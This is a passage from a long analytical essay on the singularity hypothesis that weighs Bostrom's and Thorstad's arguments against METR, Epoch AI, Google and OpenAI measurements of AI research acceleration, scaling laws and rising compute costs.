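where *O* is optimization power, the amount of design effort weighted by its quality, and *R* is recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a machine improves itself, *O* may rise in proportion to *I*. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. Bostrom obtained a finite-time singularity by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, with *R* proportional to 1/*I*. This makes the rate of growth proportional to *I*², which corresponds to a returns parameter of 2.

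He based the assumption on the history of computing. Suppose that machine capability doubles every 18 months while people put in a constant amount of effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so if the effort stays the same, the effort per unit must halve every time. Now suppose that the machine starts to contribute, at first as much as all the people together and then in proportion to its intelligence. With *I* starting at 1 and time in months, the equation becomes

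$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\, I\,(1 + I)$$

In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months instead of 18 and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom considered it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and years.

He offered five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly simplify and speed up the first simulated brain. A system could absorb far more knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress. It could run on more or faster hardware. A single insight about software might be all that was missing. Or a system might become good enough at general reasoning to use it to improve itself.

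### The case for doubt

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the singularity hypothesis's further claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period.

His first reason for doubt is that such growth is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so its proponents need very strong evidence. The second is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The third is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, just as an algorithm can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of its running time cannot be shortened. The fourth is that finite resources and the laws of physics eventually slow every route to better AI. The fifth is that exponential growth in computing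 power has brought at best linear gains on tasks related to intelligence, including chess and Go.

The burden of proof matters most, because the other four reasons make an explosion harder but don't rule it out. Thorstad holds that to meet this burden, proponents must show that an explosion is likely, not just that it is physically possible or compatible with the evidence.

Thorstad then examines Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, while the thesis has to hold through a long series of improvements. He also argues that Chalmers's example conflates intelligence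 with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, he argues, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing's lead over an average person was small.

These objections defeat the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers himself claimed only that it had "some plausibility."

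Thorstad finds Bostrom's first three reasons believable but too weak. Simulated brains, larger data sets and better hardware would all bring improvements, but nothing suggests that the improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence. Having the Library of Congress, for example, has not made humanity superintelligent. The other two reasons, a decisive insight and a shift to self-improvement, mostly restate the hypothesis.

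He also rejects both of Bostrom's historical assumptions. Hardware has improved at roughly the assumed pace, but intelligence has not kept up. The effort was not constant either, since the research needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

The second correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so the last doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first. It took only eighteen times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still produce a singularity. But if each doubling of hardware adds only one unit of intelligence, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold and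 no explosion follows. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

### Who has to prove what

In a 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis "implausible." In the published version, he calls them "undersupported," which is all that the weakness of his opponents' arguments can show. Yet he also writes there that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial." This stronger claim depends on the low initial probability he assigns to the hypothesis as well as the flaws he finds in Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments.

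Chalmers argues that opponents should say which obstacle will stop the process, and proponents should argue that none will. He also argues that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the discussion justified even if the probability is very low, though it says that nobody has investigated the underlying assumptions in detail. A person can accept that the subject deserves study and still agree with Thorstad that a singularity is unlikely.

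Some of Thorstad's critics deny that the claim is extraordinary. They point out that standard models of economic growth already include diminishing returns and still predict runaway growth if AI can replace human labor, including in research, and if the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Jones's model with AI researchers is one example. A defender of Thorstad answers that diminishing returns were only one of his five reasons, and that anyone can offset them in a model by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. Thorstad is asking for evidence that such an assumption is true.

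This answer describes Thorstad's argument correctly, but the models still weaken his starting point. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. The question is then how fast research advances when its workforce can be copied. No such workforce has existed, so the rarity of explosive growth elsewhere is limited evidence about that. The models support a big acceleration better than they support the full hypothesis as he defines it, because machines that did every existing job could multiply economic output without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

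### Whether copies multiply output

Chalmers had already suggested that even if machine intelligence has a limit not far above the human level, faster and more numerous machines might have almost the same effect as more intelligent ones. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author respond to Thorstad and other skeptics with a case for rapid progress. They define the singularity hypothesis more loosely, as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that a weak version of this hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that the weak version is nearly as worrying. If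 powerful AI emerges more slowly, rival projects have more time to compete and people have more time to learn and react, so it is harder to argue that a single system would take control.

In their mathematical model, the number of AI researchers grows by default in proportion to effective computing power, which reflects better software as well as more chips. One critic objected that an AI model's accuracy improves only linearly when the computing power behind it grows exponentially. Davidson's co-author replied that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks in parallel rather than all on the same answer.

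He then asked readers to imagine a laboratory that could either copy a talented human researcher, Ava, or hire more people. The copies would start with identical knowledge but could retrain and develop their own ideas. New hires would come from a limited pool of talent, so as the laboratory hired more of them, their average ability would fall further below Ava's. The critic accepted that a few copies might raise output almost proportionally. But he thought that science needs disagreement between different kinds of people, and that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her biases and blind spots.

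Whether Jones's model produces a singularity could depend on how this dispute is resolved. With the earlier example values of λ = 0.8 for duplicated effort and β = 0.6 for ideas getting harder to find, the returns parameter is 1.2. If copies of the same researcher duplicate each other's work enough to lower λ to 0.5, the parameter falls to 0.9 and there is no singularity. Davidson's co-author conceded that proportional growth in the AI workforce is not a conceptual truth, but remained confident that the assumption was approximately right.

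### Which premises need data

Some steps in these arguments need no evidence. One is Good's inference that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Another is that if each generation is better than the last by the same ratio, the machines will eventually exceed any given level. Neither step shows that the ratio will stay the same.

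A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences applied the same form of argument to teaching, to show that the form doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Suppose people train a "superteacher" who is better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that the proportionality thesis holds for teaching, partly because the human brain has limited capacity. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to use facts about AI design to show that designing AI is different. Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

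Thorstad's arguments also depend on both logic and facts. Researchers can calculate how much a bottleneck limits the total gain, but they have to observe AI research to learn which parts are hard to speed up. He argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research will face diminishing returns too. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't establish how quickly returns diminish or whether a growing AI workforce can compensate.

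Experiments on existing systems can test some of this, for example whether doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doubles the number of useful results. The later stages of an intelligence explosion are harder to study because they involve systems nobody has built. Thorstad criticized Chalmers for extrapolating from one early success to the whole future of AI. Thorstad's own evidence on diminishing returns calls for the same caution, since most of it comes from research done by people.

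## Whether measured AI capability is rising in a straight line

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them. If this has already made research much faster, capability should have started to rise more steeply. Published measurements disagree on whether it has. The best released models have gained about the same number of index points each year since 2024, and Google found no overall speed-up in its own AI research. But METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before.

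### Released models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Since GPT-4, the best score on the ECI has risen along two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025, dates the change to April 2024. After that month the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, scored 167. That is 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

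A single straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would rise about 12 points a year, which is faster than scores rose in the first year and slower than they rose in the last two. The "steady" progress in the debate therefore goes back only about two and a half years.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a similar bend in four measures of progress. Three sped up around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, fits one straight line. This may be because WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily miss a bend. The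 timing of the speedup in the other three measures suggests that a new way of training models caused it, rather than AI systems helping with research.

### METR's competing doubling times

METR's time horizon has risen faster since 2024 too, but estimates of how much faster differ widely. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks for the original series because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. METR published the first estimate in the table below in 2025 and the other three, which use a larger set of tasks, in January 2026.

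| Series | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last three estimates use the same tasks and differ only in their starting dates. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, reports that METR had already suspected a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but had only six data points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth per year.

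The ECI provides a rough check on METR's time-horizon estimates, because between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the time horizon doubled for about every 4.1 points the index rose. At that rate, a rise of 8 points a year corresponds to a doubling every six months, which is close to METR's long-run estimate. A rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 100 days, which is between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Both series therefore show a change of pace around 2024, though they are not fully independent, since both include a lot of programming.

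How much progress a new model shows also depends on the success rate required. METR first measured a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a record at the time. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so someone who needs reliable results would have seen little improvement.

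In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The method needs tasks that a model fails, and too few of those were left. Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours, a model solves six of the ten tasks of that length, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45 percent. METR's curve then gives a 50 percent horizon of about 26 hours. If the model solves one more task, the horizon rises to 43 hours.

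The problem had already appeared in February with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy". The bottom of the range is below the estimate for GPT-5.2 and the top is eleven times that estimate, so the measurement is compatible with anything from no progress in those two months to more than three doublings.

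In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the whole series, arguing that METR took its human working times from a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long but the doubling time stays the same, whereas if that factor grows with the length of the task, the doubling time is wrong as well.

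### Readings on longer and messier work

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Models did less well on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. The exponential trend may therefore apply only to tasks that a program can check.

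OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of OpenAI researchers' tasks that the company's AI agents complete on their own. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the estimated share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents thus succeeded more often at the longer tasks in October than at tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months.

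That pace is a little slower than METR's, but the horizon is much shorter. A success rate just under 50 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50 percent horizon of about three hours at most. METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

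### Google's straight line

Google looked for signs of faster research when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety work Dragan and Popa presented on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," where "end-to-end" means the whole process of making better AI. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of this research while people remain involved. Google's General Capability Index reportedly rose by about 0.1 points a month for two years, with no speed-up that Google credits to AI. Outside Google, the straight line matters more than the size of the monthly rise, because the index's points have no known relation to those of the ECI.

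AI's share of Google's new code grew quickly over the same period. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI wrote a quarter of it in 2024, half by the autumn of 2025 and three quarters by April 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said his engineers had finished one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year before.

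These figures are compatible with a steadily rising index, since writing code is only part of the work of improving a model. If coding took up a fifth of the time, doing it instantly would make the whole process only 25 percent faster. The figures also cover all of Google, not only its AI researchers.

Google's result is weaker evidence about what AI contributed, because AI assistance might have kept the line straight by making up for ideas getting harder to find. Testing this would require knowing how fast the index would have risen without AI.

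### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has promised stricter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the company said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

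METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff saw test scores of unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, the companies give it access to their models.

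The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Analysts fit two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

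*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes METR's more cautious overall judgment. METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change.

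METR's estimate of AI's part in the speed-up is much less certain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Since the measured factor is 1.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued.

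Staff gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers rather than doing research on its own.

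Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much."

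The assessment is still the best public evidence of feedback from AI to AI research, because METR had seen the internal data and had not expected this result. Anthropic's critics could in principle repeat the measurement of the slope ratio, but the 80 percent figure is an expert guess that readers have to take on trust.

### Whether the findings conflict

The findings about Google and Anthropic conflict only if both are taken to show what AI does to AI research in general, since research can speed up at one company and not at the other. AI writes most of the new code at both companies, but by their own figures only one has sped up, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research.

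The contrast between Anthropic and the public ECI is harder to explain. On the public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in November 2025, a rise of about 14 points a year, which is close to the pace of the best models overall. A rise 1.9 times as fast would be 26 points a year, but the best public score grew by only about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

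Models that nobody outside Anthropic can use may be part of the explanation. METR's data include three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released its Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 instead of 1.9 when part of the internal data was missing.

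But secrecy alone doesn't make the internal line steeper than the public one. If a company always released its models six months after finishing them, the two lines would have the same slope, with the public one six months behind. The slopes differ only if the delay has grown or if the speed-up is too recent to have reached the released models. In the second case, the public index should bend upward within months.

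The two indices also measure different work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's contains more agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming jobs by itself, while Epoch AI's contains more mathematics. If Anthropic's models improved mainly at coding, its index would rise faster than Epoch AI's. Estimates also become less certain when models get almost everything right, because a few lucky or unlucky answers then change the estimated ability a lot. Without harder tests, an index flattens even if the models keep improving.

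The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline, and METR admits that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 30 percent higher than the measured one, the speed-up shrinks from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. It depends on the break date too, because starting the second line just before a strong model makes the slope steeper.

A trend can bend upward even when no company's growth has sped up. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic's grew tenfold, so the total sped up because Anthropic's share increased. The best score on a capability index can bend for the same reason, when a company whose models have been improving faster all along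 takes the lead. This cannot explain METR's result, which concerns a single company.

The two bends could also mean that progress is speeding up repeatedly. Epoch AI found that the ECI's slope nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, and METR found that Anthropic's slope nearly doubled in late 2025. If both changes belonged to one series, its slope would rise from 8 to 15 to about 28 points a year, and the trend would be a curve rather than a straight line. So far, no single public series shows both changes.

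### Telling a line from a curve

Based on the growth equations, one could tell the possibilities apart by timing equal steps on an index, for example every 15 points. If progress is linear, every step takes the same time. If it is heading toward a finite-time singularity, each step takes less time than the last, and if it follows an S-curve, the steps eventually take longer.

The table shows how many months each step would take on four hypothetical paths. Each step takes three quarters as long as the one before it on the accelerating path, and a third longer on the flattening path.

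| Step | Steady | One-time doubling of pace | Accelerating | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 6.8 | 21.3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 5.1 | 28.4 |
| All four | 48 | 30 | 32.8 | 77.8 |

A one-time doubling completes the first four steps slightly sooner than an acceleration would. After that, the path with one doubling continues at six months per step, while the accelerating path completes all its remaining steps within the next 15 months. METR compared one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it, which is not enough to tell these cases apart. A further rise in the slope would be evidence of acceleration, especially if computing power and staff grew no faster than before. If the slope stayed at its new level through 2027, a one-time gain would be the better explanation.

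The estimates for Anthropic's models rose during 2026. Mowshowitz recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later figures were 1.7 and 1.9. This could be the start of a curve, but the last increase came from adding unreleased models, and all three values lie within METR's confidence interval.

An S-curve is just as hard to recognize early, but there is at least one reason to expect flattening. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers sped up progress by rapidly shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their computing power, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no general slowdown yet.

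Different tests run out of difficult questions at different times, so measures that do not depend on test questions would help. OpenAI has proposed one, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. It tracks the perplexity of models before they are further trained for particular uses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity does not translate directly into useful work, but if the perplexity trend and the capability indices bent at the same time, the change would be harder to attribute to the choice of benchmarks.

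### How extrapolations have fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI in recent years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research, followed by an intelligence explosion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths assumed in the scenario with those that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Estimates that derive METR's horizon from ECI scores were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41.

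Naam's comparison shows that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do reliably in real research. This alone doesn't show that progress is slow, because a horizon that is always 33 times too long would still have the right doubling time. Naam therefore adds that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. However, OpenAI's own success rates on harder tasks rose considerably from March to October. Both can be true if agents improved mostly at tasks they still often fail.

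*AI 2027* looks too cautious about the speed of research. Mowshowitz points out that a doubling of the pace by October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because most of AI's contribution at Anthropic comes from assisting people, the scenario can be roughly right about how much AI helps researchers even if it is far off about how long a task AI can finish alone.

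Some extrapolations remain untested because the measurements don't extend far enough. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post on Mythos Preview, converted the model's jump in ECI score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon within two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, that put Mythos Preview at 87 hours. METR's result of at least 16 hours neither confirms nor refutes this estimate.

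Surveyed experts have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

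## Whether the cost of progress rises faster than the gain

The best score on the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. Over the same period, spending on AI computing in the United States has more than doubled every year, so each point has cost more than the one before. Many doubts about a singularity start from this rising cost. How much it supports them depends on how fast the cost rises, what the money buys and whether progress could continue without more spending.

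### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the prediction error followed a power law:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of error equal to the logarithm of perplexity, and *C* is the computing power used in training. Doubling *C* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, which lowers it by 3.4 percent. Ten times the computing power lowers it by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times as much, and halving it again takes another factor of a million.

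These are very poor returns, but they were predictable, so developers could estimate what a larger model would achieve before they paid for it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how AI companies extrapolated the laws and invested heavily in chips. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, twenty doublings take just under twelve years.

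In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same computing power, a model a quarter of the size that read more text did better. Their formula also included a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

$$L = E + kC^{-0.15}$$

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. Only the remainder shrinks with more computing power. With an exponent of about 0.15, halving that remainder takes about 90 times as much computing power. The two papers describe the same kind of experiment, and most of the difference between 90 and a million comes from whether "error" includes the unavoidable part.

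Both laws are about predicting text, which is only indirectly related to doing useful work. Since 2024, developers have also relied on two methods that the early laws did not cover: reinforcement learning after initial training, and letting a model write out longer reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it published charts in which accuracy on a mathematics exam rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on either method. Ord compared the two slopes in a 2025 essay. Raising accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times as much computing power with longer reasoning, and would take about 10,000 times as much with reinforcement learning.

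So the newer methods have diminishing returns too. But they gave developers a second way to improve models, one where the first gains still took little computing power, and this may be why the ECI began to rise faster in 2024. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their users, whereas longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. In an extreme case from December 2024, ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI on abstract puzzles, found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles. Using 172 times as much computing power raised this to 87.5 percent, which roughly halved the share of puzzles it failed.

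### Linear gains in older fields

This pattern predates language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines records of performance and computing power in five fields. In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount every time computing power grew tenfold.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
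| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to the real molecule |
| Weather prediction | A third of a degree in three-day forecasts |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points in BP's drilling success rate |

Economists usually assume that doubling an input multiplies output by some constant factor, even if the factor is small. In these fields, however, doubling the input added only a constant amount to output.

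Chess shows how the work needed for progress can grow faster than the gain. The number of positions a program must examine multiplies with every move it looks ahead. If each player always has ten options, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. Looking two moves further therefore takes a hundred times as much work.

Thompson and colleagues' figure comes to 73 Elo points per doubling of computing power, since a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. The engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had expected 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. At these rates, a program needs 2.6 to 3.2 times as much computing power each year to keep gaining 100 points a year. To gain 1,000 points, it needs 14,000 to 100,000 times as much.

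But the returns look better when measured by the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's, which grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which quadruples this ratio. Returns still diminish, but much less than in rating points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from computing power. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings to it, which leaves 12 percent for better algorithms and everything else. But programs and computers improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. According to a study the paper cites, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to reach that level a few years later, so software must have contributed a good deal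 more than the 12 percent figure implies.

Oil exploration became harder because the easier wells were running out. With constant computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. The benefit of more computing power also varied a lot between companies, so the figure for BP is not typical of the industry.

Thompson and colleagues expected progress to slow in many fields as chip prices fell more slowly, because exponentially more computing power would then cost exponentially more money. In AI, companies have so far paid these rising costs.

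### More researchers for the same progress

Researchers made chips cheaper for decades by improving them, but this took more and more people. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that maintaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that if the number of researchers rises and growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less. Research productivity in chipmaking therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its former level, a decline of 6 to 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other industries, products and firms.

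Thorstad counts this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But in Jones's growth model, the same numbers are evidence for one. An explosion in that model requires λ/β to be above 1, and when growth is steady, λ/β equals technology's growth rate divided by the research workforce's. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the workforce doubled about four times. The ratio is therefore about 5, far above 1.

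Suppose that AI systems running on these chips had done the research. Each doubling of chip capacity would have doubled the number of researchers, but keeping up the pace required only about 15 percent more researchers per doubling. Each doubling would therefore have taken less time than the one before. Runaway growth can thus occur even when research productivity falls sharply, as long as the technology also supplies the researchers.

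This is no forecast for AI. Transistors are not intelligence, and chip research also needs laboratories and factories that nobody can copy like software.

### What a point of progress costs now

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The newsletter *Import AI 459* gives their spending figures as $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

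If the ECI's best score rose by about 15 points in each of the last two years, each point cost $6 billion in 2024 and almost $15 billion in 2025. These amounts greatly overstate the cost of research because they include the cost of serving users. But if research's share of spending stayed about the same, the research cost per point rose 2.4-fold in a year.

Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Garicano and Imas find AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. As with transistors, this alone doesn't rule one out. According to Smith, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding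 them.

According to METR's assessment of Anthropic, faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up there. The gain from each doubling of training compute therefore seems to have risen at that one company. The total cost per point may still have risen, since Anthropic also pays for staff and for experiments that don't end up in a finished model.

According to *Is Compute the New Oil?*, a newsletter essay, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centers and chips, up from about $410 billion in 2025. In the third quarter they spent $208.7 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

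Only part of this spending is for better models. The same chips that train a model also run it for users, and according to the essay, an AI agent can use more computing power on one request than hundreds of chatbot prompts did in 2023. Where companies build data centers to meet demand, spending rises because customers are using more AI, which has little to do with whether research is getting harder. Data centers also last for years, so some of the money spent in 2026 will pay for models that appear much later.

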